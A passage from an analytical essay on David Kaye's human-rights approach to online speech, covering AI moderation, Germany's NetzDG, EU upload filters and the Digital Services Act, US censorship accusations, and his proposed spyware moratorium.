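His description of automated moderation is also out of date. He wrote that algorithms, unlike humans, could not evaluate cultural context or detect irony, and so were more likely to block too much. That was a fair description of keyword filters and DeepText. A current language model can read a post alongside the surrounding conversation and the platform's written rule, and often tell a slur from a quotation or a joke. Humans are also worse at judging context than his comparison implied. Meta's moderators, for example, allowed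 the Croatian video about Serbs.

Better models do not remove every cause of excessive deletion. If a company loses little by deleting an innocent post and risks a fine by keeping an illegal one, it has a reason to set even an excellent model to delete in doubtful cases. A model that can recognise irony may also still make many mistakes, especially in languages with little text to learn from. To judge this, the public needs the error and appeal figures that Kaye asked for. Calls for disclosure continue in *The human cost of unregulated AI tools* (2026), a Human Rights Watch article on AI-generated sexual abuse, which asks platforms to reveal how they train and use their AI tools and how they enforce their rules.

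Even when moderation technology works well and a removal is correct, the user needs to know that the platform removed the post and which rule it broke. A language model can write a fluent explanation for every deletion, but the explanation may not describe what led to the decision. Published decisions on similar posts would help users check the explanation.

The case for human review is more debatable. Kaye objected that automated complaint systems lacked discretion, attention to context and independence. A good model may now handle context better than a moderator who has a minute per post, so accuracy alone no longer clearly favours the human. Independence is a separate problem, because a model that hears appeals against its own deletions may well repeat its mistakes, and another model from the same company might share them. A human with the time and authority to overrule the system is still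 a reasonable safeguard in serious cases, but a platform would struggle to provide one for every complaint.

The biggest omission is generative AI. Kaye wrote about systems that rank, remove or target material, but said little about systems that create it. The UN and regional experts on free expression addressed generative AI in the OSCE's *Joint Declaration on Artificial Intelligence, Freedom of Expression and Media Freedom* (2025). They saw both benefits and risks, and said it breaks down barriers of language and technical knowledge.

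### Kaye's later views and the new AI laws

Since leaving the UN post, Kaye has continued to argue for human rights law as the basis of AI governance. Kaye (2023), in *The race to lead on AI risks sidelining human rights*, warned that governments competing for leadership might avoid the central dangers. Kaye (2024), in *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, reviewed proposals from experts appointed by the UN Secretary-General. He praised the experts for relying on international law but criticised them for never mentioning the UN's human rights office or the Guiding Principles. He was also puzzled that they identified concentrated power as a basic problem without discussing competition law. In 2018, he had recommended regulating technology monopolies.

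The same essay is about AI governance in general rather than chatbots in particular. Kaye welcomed the experts' attention to discrimination, disinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons, but complained that much of the debate had treated AI as "science-fiction, civilization-ending tools". The UN's human rights office has since taken such dangers more seriously. In September 2026 its head, Volker Türk, warned of existential risk and called for international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Türk also objected that a handful of men held almost unlimited power over AI, which is close to Kaye's complaint about concentrated power.

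In 2024 Kaye wrote that the Council of Europe's draft AI treaty was the only leading initiative expressly founded on international law. The Council is a human rights organisation separate from the European Union. Kaye had already praised its work in a 2019 post on Freedex, after what he called an "exceptionally strong" conference in Helsinki. The treaty and the EU's AI Act both passed in 2024.

The treaty adopts his main principle. It requires activities throughout an AI system's life to be "fully consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law", in the words of Council of Europe guidance. It also provides for impact assessment, notice and remedies. But it binds only states that ratify it, and it is weaker on companies. States must apply it to public authorities and companies acting for them, but may choose different measures to address the risks from other companies.

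Kaye had been wary of comprehensive AI laws like the EU's AI Act, though the Act's duties vary with the risk. It binds companies directly, but as adopted its strictest duties mostly did not cover the uses he had examined. It classed systems for targeting job advertisements as high-risk, but not ordinary news feeds or moderation tools. Only some organisations that use high-risk systems, chiefly public bodies and providers of public services, had to assess the effects on fundamental rights. The provision closest to his concern about opinion banned certain manipulative techniques, but only if they distort people's behaviour and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A separate EU law on platforms covers appeals against deleted posts.

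CIVICUS, an alliance of civil society groups, says the European Commission and Parliament took steps to weaken the Act's safeguards after its adoption. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the duties for high-risk systems. Most of those duties were due to apply from August 2026.

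## What should governments do, and what should they leave alone?

Kaye wants governments to make platforms open about their rules and to let courts decide which posts are illegal. He objects to laws that threaten companies with fines for misjudging illegal posts, or that push them to screen posts before they are published. He wanted much firmer action on spyware, and in 2019 he asked governments to halt all sales until they had safeguards.

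### *Speech Police*

*Speech Police* describes how three American companies, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter, came to decide what much of the world may say online. Kaye reports on Facebook's "mini-legislative" meetings, where staff debate the rules, and on the European Commission's closed-door negotiations. He summarised the argument in a June 2019 talk, published by the Carnegie Council as *La police de la parole* (2019). He said the companies started with the modest rules expected from "tech bros in Silicon Valley" and within about fifteen years had rule-making teams, appeal procedures and thousands of moderators. He thought the old debate over whether a platform is a publisher or a host did not account for this power. In Myanmar, where Facebook was effectively the internet, people could not simply leave for another site.

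Americans mostly left these decisions to the companies. In 2019 politicians in Washington were starting to discuss competition law, but Kaye saw almost no debate there about regulating content. Europeans wanted platforms to follow European law, and he considered their debate richer and entirely legitimate. But he thought that governments trying to restrain the companies had, paradoxically, given them the job of interpreting national law, with no court or public agency to correct them. Compliance also costs money, which favours the companies that already dominate.

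Kaye would instead bring public institutions into the process. Courts would decide whether a post is illegal, governments would publish their removal demands, and police would stop phoning a platform's local office to ask for a quiet deletion. He doubted that breaking up the companies would solve the problem. About 85% of Facebook's users lived outside the United States, and separating it from Instagram and WhatsApp would leave several huge forums that still needed rules.

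The claim about market power is the weakest part of Kaye's argument. When an audience member pointed out that WeChat and TikTok were gaining users fast, Kaye answered that he had written a book about American platforms. TikTok has since become one of Europe's largest platforms, so regulation evidently did not close the market to a rich newcomer. Germany's law also exempted smaller networks, which spared start-ups its costs until they had grown. Who interprets the law matters however many companies there are, and that question is central to Kaye's objections to the German law.

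### Germany's NetzDG

In 2015 Germany decided to take in about a million refugees and other migrants. Far-right users incited hatred against them on Facebook, and arsonists attacked refugee centres. Heiko Maas, the justice minister, got the platforms to agree to a voluntary code for removing hate speech that German law prohibits. By early 2017 he had decided the code was not working, and in June parliament passed the Network Enforcement Act (NetzDG).

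The act covered 22 provisions of the criminal code, ranging from insult to threats of violence, and allowed fines of up to €50 million, according to Human Rights Watch's *Germany* (2018). After a complaint, a platform had 24 hours to remove "manifestly unlawful" content and generally seven days to deal with other unlawful content. It also had to publish regular reports on how it handled complaints. The fines were for systematic failures, so a platform would not normally be fined for a single wrong decision.

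Kaye wrote to the German government on 1 June 2017, while the bill was before parliament. He accepted that the state may act against terrorism, child abuse images and incitement, but he objected to the bill's method. *The Digital Berlin Wall* (2020), a paper from The Future of Free Speech, quotes his objection that Article 19 does not let a state prohibit speech under "vague and ambiguous criteria". His examples were insult and defamation. In his 2019 report on hate speech, Kaye made a similar complaint about section 130 of the criminal code, which punishes inciting hatred against national, racial or religious groups in a way that could disturb the public peace. The section does not define "incite" or "hatred".

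This objection is weaker than it looks, because German courts have spent decades interpreting the section, and Kaye cites a 2008 ruling by the Federal Court of Justice in a footnote. A German criminal lawyer may know fairly well what the section covers, but a moderator with 24 hours to act and a long queue of complaints probably does not.

He also objected that companies would be acting as judges. ITI Germany reported in *Germany receives letter from UN Special Rapporteur on Freedom of Expression* (2017) that he concluded that making companies liable for users' posts without judicial oversight is incompatible with human rights law. He expected the short deadlines and high fines to make companies delete lawful posts as a precaution. The bill also required platforms to store removed material and information about the users who posted it. He feared that complainants could obtain users' identities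 without a court's prior approval, which would endanger anonymous speech, including lawful speech.

The German government, in *Response of the German authorities to an alert dated 28 April 2017*, denied that the bill endangered free expression, saying it would make networks deal faster and more thoroughly with complaints about content that was already criminal. *Enforcement Through the Network* quotes Maas as saying that such content itself damages "our culture of debate, and ultimately freedom of expression". This is a serious argument on Kaye's own terms, because threats that drive a refugee off Facebook also silence that refugee. The government also said it had made the draft more flexible since Kaye reviewed it.

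Theil, in *The German NetzDG*, accepts that the act could stifle some expression but considers it a significant step in the right direction. The Counter Extremism Project's *Germany's NetzDG* (2019) argues that the act was too weak. Platforms had no duty to stop people from re-uploading a deleted terrorist video, so someone had to report each new copy. The group also complained that Germany had never clarified what "obviously illegal" meant, so it shared Kaye's concern about vagueness even though it wanted a tougher law.

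The evidence on excessive deletion is mixed. The Future of Free Speech reports that one platform received complaints about 1,050 items and deleted or blocked 349. Insult was the most common ground for complaint, with 370 items, while incitement to hatred came fourth with 160. The platform left up two-thirds of the reported items, so it was clearly not deleting everything to be safe. But the figures do not show how many of the 349 items were lawful, or how many other posts the platform removed under its own terms. *Enforcement Through the Network* cites satirical tweets taken down because of the act, but examples cannot establish how often this happened. To find out, independent lawyers would have to review a random sample of deleted posts, but Kaye complained that the companies, Facebook above all, resisted giving researchers access.

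*Cross-fertilizing Online Censorship* (2020) counts at least 13 other countries that had adopted or proposed laws similar to Germany's NetzDG, and most of them cited it as a justification. Freedom House, an American group that rates political freedom, classed five of these countries as "not free", including Russia, Venezuela and Vietnam. Several required platforms to remove vague categories of speech such as "anti-government propaganda". Kaye thought that Russia and Singapore would have restricted speech even without Germany's example, and that European rhetoric about online dangers mainly gave such governments an excuse.

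### Upload filters

In 2018 the European Union was negotiating a copyright directive. Article 13 of the draft required platforms that host large amounts of user uploads to get a licence for copyrighted works, or make "best efforts" to keep unlicensed ones off their sites. The draft did not mention filters, but Kaye predicted in a UN letter to the European Commission, *OL OTH 41/2018* (2018), that platforms would install them anyway, because the duty was vague and filtering was safer than risking a lawsuit.

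Suppose a student posts a film review that includes a twenty-second clip. Under a system that relies on complaints, the review goes online, the studio objects, and the student can reply that criticism is a lawful use. A court can settle the dispute if necessary. A filter, by contrast, recognises the clip and blocks the review before anyone sees it. No judge has considered the case, and the student has to justify publishing, although Article 19(3) puts the burden of justification on whoever restricts speech. This is why Kaye called filtering "pre-publication censorship". He also doubted that filters could recognise lawful uses such as parody, teaching or criticism.

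The draft directive let users complain to the platform. Techdirt's *UN Free Speech Expert* quotes Kaye's objection that profit-motivated companies "lack the qualities of independence and impartiality" needed to provide remedies for human rights violations. Users might also lose access to the directive's complaint procedure if a platform claimed that their upload had broken its terms of service. Kaye preferred a system in which the platform forwards a complaint about an upload to the person who posted it, with a fast court procedure for urgent cases. Before the final vote he repeated, in Freedex's *EU must align copyright reform with international human rights standards, says expert* (2019), that filtering was neither necessary nor proportionate.

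Copyright owners thought these fears were exaggerated. The British Copyright Council noted that the proposal prohibited measures that stopped lawful uploads, and that platforms would probably have to recognise only a small amount of unlicensed material. This describes the text fairly, but Kaye objected that the available software could not do what the text required.

In December 2018 Kaye and the UN rapporteurs on privacy and counter-terrorism raised similar objections to a draft EU regulation on terrorist content. *Terrorist Content Regulation* (2018), by the European digital rights network EDRi, summarises their letter. The rapporteurs thought the definition of terrorist content could cover journalism because it ignored intent. They also objected that platforms had too little time to assess a removal order before obeying it, and that the authority issuing the order did not have to be independent.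 The draft also let officials "refer" posts to a platform for removal under the platform's own terms, which the rapporteurs considered a way around human rights law.

A video that a militant posts as propaganda may be evidence for a war crimes prosecutor. According to Access Now's *Civil Society Letter to EP Terrorism Database* (2019), the Syrian Archive, which preserves such evidence, reported that YouTube had deleted more than 100,000 of its videos. The letter's signatories said only that filtering seemed to be the cause. This is still better evidence of harm than the NetzDG figures, because the deleted material had an identifiable public use.

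The EU adopted both laws. The 2021 terrorist content regulation kept a one-hour deadline for removal orders but dropped referrals and does not require platforms to use automated tools. The copyright directive passed in 2019, with Article 13 renumbered as Article 17, and Poland challenged it in court.

In April 2022 the EU Court of Justice upheld Article 17 but limited what it can require. The court accepted that large platforms would have to filter uploads in practice, and that this restricts free expression. But it ruled out filters that cannot adequately distinguish lawful from unlawful uploads, and held that platforms need not block material if they would have to judge its legality themselves. A platform can therefore block a complete copy of a film, but it should allow the student's review.

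Kaye lost the argument that such filtering is always disproportionate, though the court took his concern about lawful uploads seriously. Its solution depends on filters that can distinguish lawful uploads from unlawful ones. That is more plausible now than in 2018, but even an accurate filter blocks uploads before publication and without a judge's decision.

### The Digital Services Act and the American objection

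The Digital Services Act, the EU's general law on platforms, has applied in full since February 2024 and has replaced most of NetzDG. It has no 24-hour deadline. Platforms must give users reasons for a removal and hear their appeals, and users can take a dispute to an outside body. The largest platforms must also assess risks to fundamental rights, undergo audits and give researchers access to data. The act prohibits governments from imposing a general duty to monitor users' posts, but it leaves the copyright and terrorist content rules in force.

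Much of this resembles what Kaye recommended in 2019, when he asked states to require detailed public rules on hate speech and databases of companies' decisions. He also praised a French commission's proposal to have public bodies oversee platforms' systems while courts judged individual posts. The act falls short of his standard that a platform should be liable only after an independent court has ruled, with a chance to appeal. Under the act, a platform that ignores a valid notice of illegal content can lose its legal protection before any court has considered the post.

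The duty to reduce "systemic risks" is also a problem, because a regulator could tell a platform that posts about an election create a risk, and the platform might suppress them although no law prohibits them. That would fail Kaye's legality test. *Reclaiming Human Rights for Platform Governance* (Del Campo, Zara and Álvarez Ugarte, 2025) calls for restoring human rights to the centre of the field, which now concentrates on risk.

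American politicians make a broader accusation. US Vice President J.D. Vance attacked European "digital censorship" in Munich in February 2025. HIIG, a German internet research institute, takes this as an attack on the act and replies that the act's core purpose is to protect free expression from the uncontrolled power of private platforms. The House Judiciary Committee's *The Foreign Censorship Threat, Part II* (2026) accuses the European Commission of using the act to get companies to censor speech in the United States. The committee has subpoenaed ten technology companies for their communications with foreign governments.

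Kaye testified at one of the committee's hearings on 3 September 2025. In the *Written Testimony of David Kaye* (2025), he began by calling censorship a serious violation of human rights.

The Commission's public enforcement gives the accusation limited support. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, over misleading account verification, an inadequate advertising archive and researchers' access to data (Peers 2025, *The Digital Service's Act Main Character*). None of these issues required X to delete a post. Private pressure is harder to rule out, so the committee has good reason to ask for the correspondence. Kaye objects to quiet calls from the police, and his objection would apply equally if the Commission made them.

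Kaye's 2019 rule was that governments should not use "legal or extralegal threats" to make intermediaries restrict speech that the state itself could not lawfully restrict. That rule would also apply to Washington. According to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society's *A Primer on Cross-Border Speech Regulation and the EU's Digital Services Act*, the United States turned sharply towards state restrictions on speech in 2025. Media organisations paid millions of dollars to settle President Trump's defamation suits over reporting that was almost certainly legal, and news companies and advertisers gave up free speech rights to secure approval for mergers. By Kaye's logic, a regulator that approves a merger only if a broadcaster softens its coverage is restricting speech, even if no law mentions the coverage.

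### Spyware

Kaye was much less cautious about regulation in *Surveillance and human rights* (2019), his report to the UN Human Rights Council. He cited an estimate by the campaign group Privacy International that more than 500 companies were selling surveillance products to governments in 2016. One was NSO Group, an Israeli company whose Pegasus software can take data from a phone without its owner noticing. Citizen Lab, a Canadian research group, had found people targeted with Pegasus in 45 countries, though this does not mean that 45 governments had bought the software.

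From 2015, Mexican journalists who covered corruption and the drug trade received text messages with links that would infect their phones with spyware. An Ethiopian-born American in Maryland who gave technical help to Ethiopian exiles alleged that a program called FinSpy had recorded his family's video calls and every key he pressed, and had sent the data to Ethiopia. Such spying can silence people even when no posts are removed, because sources stop talking to a journalist whose phone may be infected.

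Kaye concluded that a system for controlling these tools "hardly exists". The main international agreement on exports of such technology, the Wassenaar Arrangement, was not designed to protect human rights, and Israel had not joined it. After one of its staff received a suspicious message, Amnesty International asked Israel's defence ministry to revoke NSO's export licence. The ministry's export agency would not confirm that a licence existed. Victims who tried to sue had trouble proving who had spied on them, and courts were often unwilling to hear claims against foreign governments.

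He therefore called for an immediate moratorium on the sale, transfer and use of privately developed surveillance tools. Governments could resume granting export licences if there was convincing evidence of either of two things:

- Technical limits could restrict the tools to lawful uses that met human rights standards.
- The tools would go only to countries where an independent and impartial court had to authorise their use.

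Companies would have to show adequate due diligence, transparency and accountability. Kaye also wanted states to refuse a licence to any company that did not follow the Guiding Principles, which would make a voluntary standard a legal condition of doing business. Even after the moratorium, governments could use spyware only against the most serious crimes, and by default could not use it against journalists.

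The Human Rights Council did not take up the moratorium, and governments have preferred narrower measures. In November 2021 the United States put NSO on an export blacklist, and in 2023 it restricted its own agencies' use of commercial spyware. In April 2025 a group of states backed a voluntary code of practice under the Pall Mall Process, which Britain and France lead. Lawsuits are also less hopeless than they were in 2019. In 2025 a US jury ordered NSO to pay WhatsApp about $168 million over an attack on its users. The judge later cut the punitive damages to about $4 million but barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp again.

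Kaye's caution about NetzDG and his firmness about spyware both follow from the principle that a state must justify any interference with expression, whether it pushes a platform to delete a post or hacks a reporter's phone. He also wants an independent court involved in both cases. Limits on spyware sales by companies such as NSO restrict what governments can do to people who speak, without taking away anyone's right to speak.

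Kaye is less consistent about what companies can judge. He doubts that a platform can decide whether a post is illegal, yet he wants a spyware maker to detect when a government is violating human rights and shut off its software with a "kill switch". The consequences of a mistake partly justify the difference. Wrongly deleting a post silences its author, while a government wrongly cut off from spyware can still investigate in other ways. But those may not be enough in a kidnapping or a bomb plot, and states have a duty to protect the victims' rights too.

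A moratorium on every sale would have blocked those investigations along with the abusive ones, and it would not have covered tools that governments build for themselves. A ban only on sales to countries without independent judicial authorisation would have allowed the legitimate investigations to continue, and it is close to one of Kaye's own conditions for lifting the moratorium.
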